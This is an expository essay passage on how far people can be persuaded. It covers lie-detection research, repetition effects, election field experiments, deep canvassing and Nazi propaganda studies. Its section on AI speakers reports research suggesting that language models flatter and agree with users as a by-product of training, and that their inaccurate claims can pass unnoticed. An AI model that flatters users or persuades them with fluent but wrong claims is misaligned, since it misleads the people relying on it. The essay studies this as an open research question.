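Bond and DePaulo's figures are a problem for the evolutionary argument. In the earlier worked example, 60% of messages were honest, and believing a lie did three times as much harm as believing a truth did good. A listener who believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies would lose about 0.27 per message, and would do better to ignore everybody. Real listeners are less sceptical of true statements than people whom an experimenter has told to expect lies, so this calculation understates how well they do. But it does suggest that watching the speaker can't be what makes communication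 worthwhile. If vigilance makes it worthwhile, it must do so mainly by other means, such as comparing a claim with what one knows or remembering who has been wrong before.

Bond and DePaulo's judges also leaned towards belief, classing about 57% of statements as true. Levine explains this with truth-default theory, which is close to Michaelian's view of listeners. According to the theory, people normally take statements to be honest and don't consider the alternative unless something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else.

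Sperber and colleagues object to the idea of trust by default. They argue that people who examine a claim only when something seems wrong must already be monitoring it in some way, or they would never notice the problem. They suggest that listeners work out what a message means and assess whether to trust it at the same time. Both accounts predict that most people will believe a lie that comes without any warning sign.

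### Does understanding a claim mean believing it first?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert went further than Levine and argued that people can't understand a claim without at first accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a second step. In one experiment, participants learned supposedly Hopi words by reading sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal showing whether it was true or false. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them as the signal appeared, to interrupt the second step. When this happened, participants tended to remember false sentences as true, as Gilbert had predicted.

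Sperber and colleagues argue that the experiment shows little about ordinary belief, because participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna was a star. The sentence being false implied nothing else about the world, so they had little reason to remember that it was false. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment with sentences such as "Patrick is a good father", whose falsity does suggest other things, and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Distraction therefore seems able to leave people with false beliefs about things that don't matter to them. This is of some use to a propagandist dealing in obscure facts, but it doesn't mean that persuaders can get almost anything accepted by keeping their audience busy.

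Repetition has a more persistent effect. Experimenters show people a list of statements, later mix some of them with new ones, and ask how true each seems. People rate the repeated statements as truer, probably because familiar sentences are easier to process and people take that ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign of truth. A 2015 study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that this happens even when people know the statement is false. Someone who knows that the pleated skirt worn by Scots is a kilt will still find the claim that it is a sari slightly more believable the second time. Warning people about the effect doesn't remove it. The effect is a small rise on a rating scale, far short of a change of mind, but anyone with access to an audience can produce it without skill.

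### Why both sets of results can be true

Part of the explanation is that people can compare a claim only with the beliefs that come to mind when they hear it. Mercier (2010), in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, imagines a Frenchman called Paul, who follows football a little and hears that Brazil won the World Cup in 1964. Nothing he recalls contradicts this, so he accepts it. Yet he knows that France won in 1998 and that the tournament takes place every four years, which together rule out 1964. His friend Valérie remembers that Brazil won in 1962, so she rejects the claim. She can convince Paul just by reminding him of the two facts he already knows.

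Yaniv's students had just written down their own dates, so they could easily see when advice differed from them. Gilbert's participants had no beliefs about Monishnas. Judges in lie-detection studies usually know nothing about the stranger or the events described, so they have little to compare the story with. Together, the experiments suggest that people are cautious about claims that contradict what they have in mind but poor at spotting lies that don't.

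This fits the point in Traditions of Conflict's review that a deceiver can exploit people's credulity about messages that suit their views. For example, bank customers expect to hear from their bank about suspicious payments, so a fraudulent message about one doesn't contradict anything they know. Changing someone's politics is harder because the new view usually conflicts with the old one. Yaniv's finding about distant advice raises the possibility of changing it in small steps, each too close to the person's current view to arouse much resistance. His experiments involved only one step per question, so they can't show whether this would work.

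### When the speaker is an AI

Most of these experiments concern human sources, whose manner usually carries some information about them. A fluent answer to a technical question suggests that the speaker has studied the subject, and patient help suggests goodwill, since patience takes effort. Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that these inferences are unreliable with conversational AI. A language model writes equally polished prose whether it is right or wrong, stays warm and attentive with almost no effort, and usually has no visible interest in being believed. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the system really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities don't carry the information they would in a person. In his view, people's defences may fail to respond because nothing about the system matches what they learned to be wary of.

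People learned to discount advertising because anyone can call a product the best and the advertiser obviously wants their money. Maynard thinks that an AI's answer escapes this suspicion because it seems to have taken effort, responds to the particular person and has no obvious motive. He adds two other ways vigilance might weaken. People may ask an AI whether an argument is good or a source is trustworthy instead of checking for themselves. And because developers train models on what users prefer, the models tend to agree with users. People are good at noticing a flatterer who wants something, but an AI that flatters as a by-product of training may not show the usual signs.

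Research on lying gives some support to the idea. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A system that nearly always sounds competent should therefore arouse less suspicion, whether or not its claims are true. In experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, participants did not notice the AI's inaccurate claims.

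Maynard admits that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and his evidence is mostly indirect. He cites a 2025 experiment with nearly 77,000 participants in which AI systems changed people's attitudes, but it measured short-term shifts on particular issues, not whether people had stopped checking. A study of 666 people found that those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, but AI use could weaken critical thinking, or people who think less critically could use AI more. The effect of fluency and models' tendency to agree with users are better established, but neither shows that people are less guarded with an AI than with an equally fluent human.

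The hypothesis also concerns only part of vigilance. Trouche's participants could tell good reasoning from bad in printed arguments without knowing who wrote them. People should therefore be able to do the same with a chatbot's arguments, provided they know enough to check them. Maynard accepts something like this, and expects weaker effects when people know the subject well, compare several sources, face a high-stakes decision or have been warned that the system may mislead them. He also thinks people could learn to be suspicious of AI, as they did with advertising, although this depends on their finding out when an AI has been wrong.

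Maynard proposes several tests. One would compare AI-written text with equally fluent human text to see whether people believe the AI more than its accuracy warrants. Another would add expressions of uncertainty to an AI's answers to see whether people then scrutinise them more. Researchers could also check whether people notice flattery less often when it comes from an AI, and follow users over months to see whether they evaluate claims less as they rely on AI more. Maynard speculates that well-educated people may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and trust themselves to catch its mistakes, but he presents this as a question for research.

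### Telling people that an AI wrote it

If people are less guarded only because they don't realise they are dealing with a machine, telling them should make them more guarded. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS Nexus in 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message arguing for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert did, and told the third nothing.

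Participants' support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and labeling the author as an AI or a human expert made no significant difference. The AI-label group moved 1.04 points less than the human-label group (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). Among participants who believed the label, the gap was 1.82 points (interval from 3.74 points less to 0.10 more). The AI-label group differed from the group given no label by only 0.11 points. Most participants believed the label (95% of the AI group and 89% of the human group), so disbelief doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect. The label did matter for older participants, who moved about 3 points less when it named an AI rather than a human.

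The 9.74 points are a before-and-after change with no control group, so they may overstate how persuasive the messages were. The comparison between labels is sounder because the researchers assigned the labels at random. However, the AI label could still have reduced persuasion by up to 3 or 4 points relative to the human expert label. The study took place in the summer of 2024 and covered only policies on which few people had strong views. Both labels also described the author as an expert. Bailey and colleagues found that people give more weight to advisers who seem better informed, so a label describing a less reliable AI might well have had more effect.

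Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, factual messages may persuade people regardless of who wrote them. This is roughly what Mercier's theory predicts if people judge arguments on their merits. Maynard would expect the same result because he thinks people respond to fluency and apparent competence even when they know a machine produced them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every participant read fluent, well-argued prose.

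Experiments that vary the quality of the argument as well as its author would help show whether people are judging the content or being swayed by polish. If they are judging the content, a weak argument should fail whether a person or an AI words it. If polish is swaying them, a weak argument should do noticeably better in an AI's wording than in an ordinary person's.

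## Field experiments on election campaigns

Voters choosing between two candidates can't check their answer the way people solving a puzzle can, and they hear from both sides for months. In the 1940s the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed the same American voters repeatedly during presidential campaigns. The researchers found that few voters switched sides and that the campaigns mostly strengthened existing preferences. In 1960 the communication researcher Joseph Klapper reviewed the wider evidence and argued that exposure to mass communication rarely changes opinions much, which became known as the "minimal effects" view. Critics replied that interviews can't distinguish campaigns that have no effect from opposing campaigns that both work but cancel each other out.

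Experiments can avoid this problem. If a campaign contacts a random half of the people on its list, its rival doesn't know which half and can't cancel the effect by replying only to those people.

### Forty-nine experiments

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, the political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2017) gathered 40 studies of campaign mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, and television and online advertisements in American elections, and added nine of their own. Most of the 40 were randomised experiments, and the rest used methods that approximate one. Real campaigns chose the voters and the messages. Researchers then surveyed the voters or compared vote counts between precincts, which are small voting districts.

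Many people on a campaign's list never open the door, so when possible, Kalla and Broockman estimated the effect on the people the campaign reached. Unlike the persuasion rate, this estimate is not adjusted for people who already agreed.

| Contact | Average effect (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
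| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Party labels tell voters which candidate to choose in a general election, but not in a primary, where the candidates belong to the same party, or on a ballot measure, where people vote directly on a law. In the last two months of a general election, campaign contact persuaded about one voter in 800, and the upper end of the confidence interval is only about one in 175. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate is zero. Misreporting in surveys doesn't explain this, because the experiments that used precinct vote counts found an average effect of −0.02 percentage points.

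The published intervals imply that a single large mail experiment has about 70% of the weight in the 0.13 average, so the average mostly describes mail. The earlier studies of phone calls and doorstep visits gave an imprecise average of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman ran their own studies mainly to get more precise estimates for these methods. They worked as unpaid consultants with Working America, which is affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation.

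Working America first invited voters by post to take online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that nobody would connect the questions with a later visit. It then randomly assigned respondents to a campaign conversation or a placebo conversation. Canvassers began both in the same way, and the scripts diverged only after the right person had come to the door, so the researchers could compare the two groups using only people who had answered. In the campaign version, canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter, explained who they were, and described the candidates' records on that issue.

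The canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's experiments were skilled. In a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In North Carolina in 2016, they raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43% more than is usual for doorstep campaigns. But in four experiments that measured candidate preferences in the last two months of the 2016 general election, the pooled estimate was a loss of about a quarter of a point for the canvassers' candidates, with a standard error of 1 point. When Kalla and Broockman combined their results with earlier studies, the average effect of personal contact in the last two months was 0.58 points (interval from −0.50 to 1.66).

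### Persuasion that fades before the vote

Contact many months before an election often does seem to work. In 2006 Rick Perry, while running for re-election as governor of Texas, let researchers randomise about $2 million of his television and radio advertising. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, describe this as the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. The researchers randomly chose when the advertising would start in each of 18 media markets and how much television time each market would get, and pollsters phoned voters there every day.

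According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary of the experiment, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher on average in the weeks when his television advertisements ran. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points. Radio advertisements had no significant effect.

Kalla and Broockman found three other studies that measured early persuasion again nearer the vote. In three of the four cases, researchers could also see what the same kind of message did when the campaign used it late. The table gives effects in percentage points. (The Texas figure differs a little from J-PAL's because the calculation is different.)

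| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

All four early effects are statistically significant, but none of the other figures are. So the persuasion decayed, and the same tactics mostly stopped working as the election approached.

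Kalla and Broockman explain both patterns by what voters have in mind. Early in a campaign, a message about a candidate's record may be the only thing a voter has recently heard about the race. By election day, voters have learned most of what they care to remember from the news, and the party label outweighs much of the rest. A voter early in the campaign resembles the football fan in Mercier's example, who accepts a false date because nothing he recalls contradicts it, whereas a voter near election day can recall more to set against a message.

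J-PAL estimates that the heaviest week of advertising in Texas cost about $3 million and could shift some 700,000 voters. That is less than $5 a vote, but the effect would disappear within a week or two. If gains disappear before the next contact, they can't accumulate, however many weeks advertisers pay for. Advertisers can only hold a temporary lead while they keep buying airtime, so the budget and the election calendar matter more than the quality of the advertisement.

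### Finding the people who will move

Kalla and Broockman knew of only three studies with significant effects measured in the last two months before a general election, and they warn that all three could be flukes. In each case, the campaign had put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters and opposed a candidate with unusual weaknesses.

In Oregon in 2008, a group that supports abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many didn't know that their Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The letters corrected their beliefs about the senator and moved votes by 3.9 points. Few campaigns could copy the method, because most voters don't answer surveys and few senators disagree so much with their supporters on an issue people care about so much.

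In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left leaflets criticising the Republican governor for a law on which toilets transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well, but white voters turned against the Democrat. The organisation hadn't expected this and found out only through its own experiment. It then dropped many white voters from its list. In Ohio it likewise used an early experiment to choose which voters to visit about the presidential race.

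Kalla and Broockman report in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates* that targeting based on experiments gained Working America 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. In a Senate race in another state, the experiment-based targeting produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations. These effects may be smaller than they seem. A voter who changes sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so if Kalla and Broockman count both, 5.6 votes would mean fewer than three people in a hundred. That would be close to their published estimate of 2.75 points for the presidential race in Ohio.

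The evidence for the targeting is also weaker than the evidence for the null results. It comes from comparing changes in canvassed voters' opinions with changes in other voters' opinions over the same weeks, which assumes that the two groups' opinions would have moved in parallel without canvassing. Still, the idea is plausible. Before the experiments, the campaign didn't know which voters would listen, so its own ignorance was part of what limited its ability to persuade.

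A long relationship with voters may help too. Working America reports that its 2022 work with its own members in three states, which Kalla and Broockman studied, gained 6.9 votes per 100 contacts. Working America recruits members, so it has a reason to publicise this figure, but the result fits Mercier's view that changing minds usually takes trust built up over time.

### Do small averages hide large effects?

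An advertisement might have an average effect near zero because it pushes some people strongly one way and others the opposite way. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested this in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), using 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed representative samples one or two current campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo. They tested 49 advertisements and asked people's opinions immediately afterwards.

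An advertisement moved people's view of its target by 0.05 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale, about an eightieth of the scale's range. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and for attacks and positive messages. They varied between experiments hardly more than would be expected by chance. The *Errata* later corrected eight figures without changing any conclusion. In the *Errata*, the largest favourable weekly estimate is 0.43 points on the same five-point scale.

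This is good evidence against large, opposite effects in the groups that campaigners usually distinguish. It is weaker evidence against large effects on individuals, because a few people whose views changed a lot could be spread evenly across parties and states.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) had far more data for *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, because campaigns now run such tests themselves. They used the archive of Swayable, a company that tests advertisements, mostly for Democratic campaigns. It held 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. The archive included every test, so the failures could not have been left out.

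The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below presidential level and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. These effects were measured just after people watched the advertisement, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller ones in real campaigns. They estimate that the true effects of different advertisements had standard deviations of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively. An advertisement two standard deviations better than average would therefore move voting intentions by about 5.3 points in the 2018 races but only 1.4 points in the presidential race.

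So skill matters, but it mattered least in the race voters knew most about. No one could reliably say in advance what made an advertisement persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues coded each advertisement for its tone, messenger, emotional appeal and use of facts, but these features explained very little of the difference in persuasiveness, and some that predicted success in 2018 did not in 2020. Campaigns had to test advertisements to find the better ones, and simulations suggest that it could be worth spending over 10% of a media budget on tests.

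### Online advertising in 2020

The largest recent experiments have tested whole programmes of online advertising instead of single messages. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million, eight-month social media campaign to turn voters in five battleground states against Donald Trump in 2020. It targeted two million people whom the organisers thought persuadable. On average it neither raised nor lowered turnout, but it seemed to raise turnout slightly among people who leaned towards Biden and lower it slightly among people who leaned towards Trump. In another field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) delivered more than 1.1 million views of online advertisements and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote in each precinct.

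In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for the six weeks before the 2020 election, replacing them with other advertisements. The analysis covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including the control groups. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on people's knowledge, polarisation, opinion of Trump, turnout or donations.

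The estimates rule out a change in turnout above about 0.7 percentage points, but they are less conclusive about votes. Allcott and colleagues scored a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0, and their main estimates exclude effects larger than 0.027 on that scale. An effect just below this limit would change the gap between the candidates by nearly 2.7 points, more than Biden's winning margin in Pennsylvania.

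Their null result also rules out that an extra $1,000 of advertising for a party yielded more than 30 net votes. They compare this limit with an earlier estimate of about 6 net votes per $1,000 for television. Online advertising could therefore have been several times as cost-effective as television without the experiment detecting it.

Among presidential advertisements, 46% were meant to raise donations and 26% to change minds, and the parties showed most of them to their own supporters. Allcott and colleagues calculate that the average Democratic user saw about $1.86 worth of net Democratic advertising over the six weeks. A null result from so little advertising, so poorly targeted, doesn't establish that these voters were unpersuadable.

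### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The most striking evidence that brief contact can have lasting effects comes from the same two researchers who found the null results. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested a type of conversation that campaigners call deep canvassing. Volunteers and staff from two organisations visited voters in Miami to talk about transgender people, whom a recent county law protected from discrimination.

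In a conversation of about ten minutes, the canvassers asked for the voter's view and showed a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked the voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see the similarity to what transgender people go through. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

The design was similar to Working America's. Broockman and Kalla sent survey invitations to 68,378 registered voters and randomly assigned the 1,825 who responded to either the conversation or a placebo talk about recycling. Of these, 501 came to the door. They were surveyed after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, with the relevant questions hidden among dozens of others.

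The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on the "feeling thermometer" scale, compared with an 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant after three months, for both Democrats and Republicans.

Results on the law were less clear. In the first two surveys, the treated group did not support it more than the placebo group did. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people didn't know the word "transgender". When they added a definition at six weeks, the treated group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. They then showed everyone an attack advertisement from a campaign against a similar law. Both groups became less supportive, but the gap remained. By three months the advertisement's effect had gone, and the gap was still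 0.30 points. However, the two gaps measured after the advertisement are significant only on a one-tailed test, a looser standard.

In 2015, the journal Science retracted a similar study of canvassing on same-sex marriage after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague reported irregularities in its data. PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* reports that the retracted study's lead researcher, Michael LaCour, denied the claims but said the original data no longer existed. Replications of the new result on transgender prejudice therefore matter more than usual.

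Later canvassing experiments support a smaller effect than the first study, in Miami. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, report three more field experiments, on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorised immigrants, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places. An *Online Appendix* to a later analysis lists an effect of 0.21 standard deviations for the Miami experiment, and effects in later canvassing studies of about 0.10 for attitudes to transgender people, 0.10 to 0.11 for immigration and 0.06 for abortion. So the effect is real but probably about half as large as the first study suggested. Such a drop is common when a striking first result comes from a few hundred people.

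Researchers have also tried to find out which parts of a conversation persuade voters. In *Listen for a change?* (2025), a team including Broockman and Kalla trained some persuaders to listen especially well. Voters liked those persuaders more and thought harder about what they said, but a persuasive story worked just as well without the careful listening. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments in which persuaders did not reliably do better with people who shared their age, sex or race. This is easier to explain if listeners respond to what they hear than if they decide mainly by judging the source.

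Deep canvassing doesn't always work so well. Brock‐Petroshius and Gilens, in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti‐Carceral Attitudes?*, found that it could build support for less punitive policies but wrote that it was "not a panacea". Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026), in *Pounding the Pavement*, found signs that ordinary canvassing against campaign finance reform made voters support it more.

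Deep canvassing also seems to have a small effect on presidential vote choice. The campaign group People's Action reported that its deep canvassing in 2020 changed Trump's margin by 3.1 points. If this change came entirely from people switching sides, about three in every 200 people would have switched.

### What a null result leaves open

Several different things could produce an average effect near zero, and only some of them are limits in the target.

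Party loyalty is the clearest candidate explanation for voters' resistance to persuasion in general elections. Most American voters largely share one party's positions, so nearly everything they learn about the candidates reinforces their support for that party. More eloquent campaigning wouldn't remove this resistance. The comparison with primaries and ballot measures supports the explanation, because campaigns moved people there by 3 to 5 points on average, often in hard-fought contests. It also shows that resistance depends on the particular choice rather than being a general trait of the voter, so someone who would never leave their party may still change their mind about a sales tax.

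Even in a presidential race, loyalty may not fully explain why campaigns persuade so few voters. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, ran four survey experiments with 113,742 people in 2020 and found that messages about a candidate moved voters more when they knew less about that candidate. If people have already heard the arguments, repeating them will do little, even though the arguments may have persuaded them the first time. An experiment that tests the last leaflet can't measure the effect of the messages voters received before it. A persuader with something new to tell voters would face less resistance than one who repeats what they already know.

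Rival campaigns don't explain the nulls in the way critics of Lazarsfeld suggested, because an opponent can't respond to the treated group alone. They may still matter indirectly, since both groups hear competing messages, which can erase an early effect before election day. Decay may therefore come partly from ordinary forgetting, which is a limit in the target, and partly from what people hear next, which is a limit in the channel. The Texas experiment can't separate these two causes.

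Kalla and Broockman mostly measured the effect of one extra contact, and they acknowledge that many tiny effects could add up. Effects that small are hard to detect. With an evenly divided electorate, a simple experiment needs about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a percentage point. Asking voters beforehand how they plan to vote greatly reduces that number, but most campaign experiments were still far too small to detect such a change. Ten contacts worth half a point each would add up to 5 points if none of the effects decayed, but the evidence on decay makes that unlikely.

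Finally, the persuaders in these experiments were ordinary people with scripts or professionals making thirty-second ads. Kalla and Broockman say that campaigns might develop better messages, since researchers on voter turnout found much stronger methods after years of weak results. The Miami canvassers, some of them first-time volunteers, had lasting effects with a method that most campaigns weren't using. Human canvassers also cost a lot per conversation. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, an AI held similar conversations about immigration with American adults, and 30–40% of the initial effect remained five weeks later.

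## Historical studies of propaganda and mass media

The minimal effects tradition began with Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar who interviewed American voters in the 1940s. According to Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, he studied the 1940 presidential campaign because Hitler seemed to influence people through propaganda. He found much less manipulation than he had feared. But American presidential campaigns are usually evenly matched, so they are unlikely to show large effects. A one-sided campaign, or a state that controls what people hear for years, is a harder test of the idea that audiences resist persuasion.

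### Measuring propaganda without an experiment

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to live under a dictatorship, so they look for accidents that affected who received a message but were unrelated to what those people already thought. For example, hills block radio signals, so one of two similar villages at the same distance from a transmitter may be able to hear a station while the other cannot.

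The two villages may still differ in other ways, so researchers usually compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a party's share of the vote rises from 10% to 30% in counties where its leader spoke, and from 12% to 31% in similar counties where he did not. The party gained 20 points where he spoke and 19 where he didn't, so the estimated effect of his speeches is 1 point, not the full 20.

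This works only if the two groups would have changed equally without the speeches. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel at earlier elections. If people in the comparison group travel to hear a speech or read about it in the newspaper, this spillover will make the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes the effect of anything that reached both groups equally, such as a leader's national reputation.

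### Hitler as evidence of what one person can do

The blogger Scott Alexander used Hitler to argue against the view that the best cult leaders are about as persuasive as anyone could be. In his telling, Hitler had no money, connections or obvious talent when he joined a party of 55 members, and little more than a decade later he ruled one of the world's great powers. Alexander also wrote that some people who hated Hitler went to a speech out of curiosity and left as followers. He accepted that Hitler exploited existing racism and discontent, but replied that these are common and there has been only one Hitler. He argued more generally that the most extreme persuader on record need not be the most extreme possible.

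German officials also thought Hitler's speeches were dangerous. Bavaria banned him from speaking in public in March 1925, and many other regional governments followed. Attendance at Nazi meetings fell, and the party did badly in regional elections. After the bans ended, Hitler campaigned on an unprecedented scale, and the party's vote share rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

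Selb and Munzert tested whether Hitler's speeches caused the rise in the Nazi vote. They found records of 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They compared changes in the vote across about 1,000 counties and cities, counting a county as exposed if its centre was within ten kilometres of an appearance.

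Hitler favoured populous counties for his speeches and, from April 1932, when he began campaigning by aeroplane, places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore used factors such as a county's size, its previous Nazi vote and whether Joseph Goebbels, the party's second speaker, had been there to estimate how likely Hitler was to visit it. They matched each exposed county with an unexposed one he had been about equally likely to visit, and left out the neighbours of exposed counties in case the effect had spread.

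Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within one point of zero, measured as a share of eligible voters, and few were statistically significant. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, they did slightly worse where Hitler had spoken. The largest effect was on turnout in 1930, which was 2.4 points lower in places where he had spoken. The lower turnout seems to have hurt the Communists, which would fit reports that Nazis used violence to intimidate opponents around their events. The effects did not differ systematically with the number of visits or the size of the crowd.

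The one exception was the 1932 presidential runoff. In the first round, in March, Paul von Hindenburg won 49.5% of the vote and Hitler 30.1%. Hindenburg, the incumbent, limited campaigning for the second round to six days and did not campaign himself. Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances, up to five a day. According to IFLScience, the speeches gained him one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies, far too little to win. This resembles the television experiment in Texas, where the effect was gone within a week. Selb and Munzert looked for similar decay by counting only appearances in the last two, four, eight or twelve weeks before an election, but the results were inconclusive.

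A null result for whole counties does not rule out an effect on the people in the crowd. In a county with 100,000 eligible voters, one percentage point is 1,000 votes. Hitler's average audience was about 15,000. If they were all local voters, a one-point gain would mean he won over one in every 15 of them, and the study could easily have missed a gain that small. So the stories of overnight conversions may be true, but there were too few converts to explain how a fringe party won more than a third of the vote.

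The design also can't measure how much Hitler helped the party nationally. Voters in counties he never visited knew who he was, and he shaped the party's programme and organisation everywhere. Selb and Munzert think news of his speeches didn't travel far, because the Nazis had little access to the public media, which were mostly negative about Hitler, the press was geographically fragmented, and the party's own national paper had few readers. That makes it less likely that individual speeches had large effects elsewhere, but it doesn't show how the party would have done under another leader. Other Nazi campaigning may have worked better. Selb and Munzert cite a study of communities in Hesse that found larger Nazi gains where the party held more local events, though its method was weaker at ruling out other causes.

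Alexander's point that discontent is common but there was only one Hitler is also weaker than it looks. Mass unemployment, an elite with little loyalty to democracy and weak political institutions rarely occur together. The Nazi party was still a fringe group in May 1928, more than a year after Bavaria lifted its ban on Hitler's speeches, although Prussia's ban lasted until November. The party rose with the Depression. If many agitators are competing when a crisis arrives, one of them will probably rise with it, and people will later be tempted to credit him with extraordinary powers. In a statement from the Hertie School, where Munzert worked, the researchers concluded that Hitler's importance as a speaker was "less significant" than the political and economic conditions.

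Votes alone didn't make Hitler chancellor. The Nazi share of the vote fell to 33% in November 1932. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler two months later, after the former chancellor Franz von Papen and others persuaded him that they could control Hitler. This supports the view that an ambitious persuader may need to win over only a few well-placed people, rather than sway crowds.

### The same radio for and against the Nazis

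Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, could study a change that Selb and Munzert couldn't, because the people in charge of German radio changed while the audience stayed much the same. The researchers predicted radio signal strength in each place and compared places with good and bad reception.

In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government broadcast political news favourable to itself on the radio and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive these broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the new government filled the radio with its own propaganda, and by the election on 5 March the effect of radio had reversed. Later, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities.

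The broadcasts against Jews were most effective in places with a history of antisemitism, but in places with little such history they reduced antisemitic acts. An average across the whole country would have hidden this difference. Coppock and colleagues found almost no such variation in their tests of American election advertisements, but those advertisements were about candidates whom voters already knew, and none of them urged people to act against their neighbours.

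Audiences resisted some of this propaganda, and how much they resisted depended on their existing beliefs. But radio slowed the Nazis before they controlled it and helped them afterwards. Without access to radio, even a speaker as brilliant as Hitler had less effect on the vote than a dull news bulletin might have had. He was limited by his lack of access to radio, which he gained by taking power rather than by becoming more persuasive.

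### Mercier's explanation

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people have long had political reasons for thinking the public gullible. Since ancient Greece, critics of democracy have used the idea to argue that ordinary people would vote for the first demagogue to come along. More recently, thinkers on the left have used it to explain why workers don't rebel, arguing that workers have absorbed the ruling class's ideas.

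In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that propaganda works mostly when it agrees with what people already think or want. He draws on the historian Ian Kershaw, who found that Nazi propaganda depended heavily on existing values and prejudices and failed, for example, to win public approval for killing disabled people. Mercier also points out that Hitler played down his antisemitism in some campaigns once he saw that it didn't win votes. On this account, successful demagogues are mainly good at finding out what their audience wants to hear. They can give people a reason to act on their opinions, or show them how many others agree, without changing those opinions much.

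The finding that antisemitic radio backfired in some places fits Mercier's account well, including his claim that vigilance makes people stubborn when they don't trust the source. The account is harder to test when a message matches its audience's opinions, because propagandists choose their messages. If a party says only what its supporters like, its propaganda will match their opinions whether or not propaganda could have changed those opinions.

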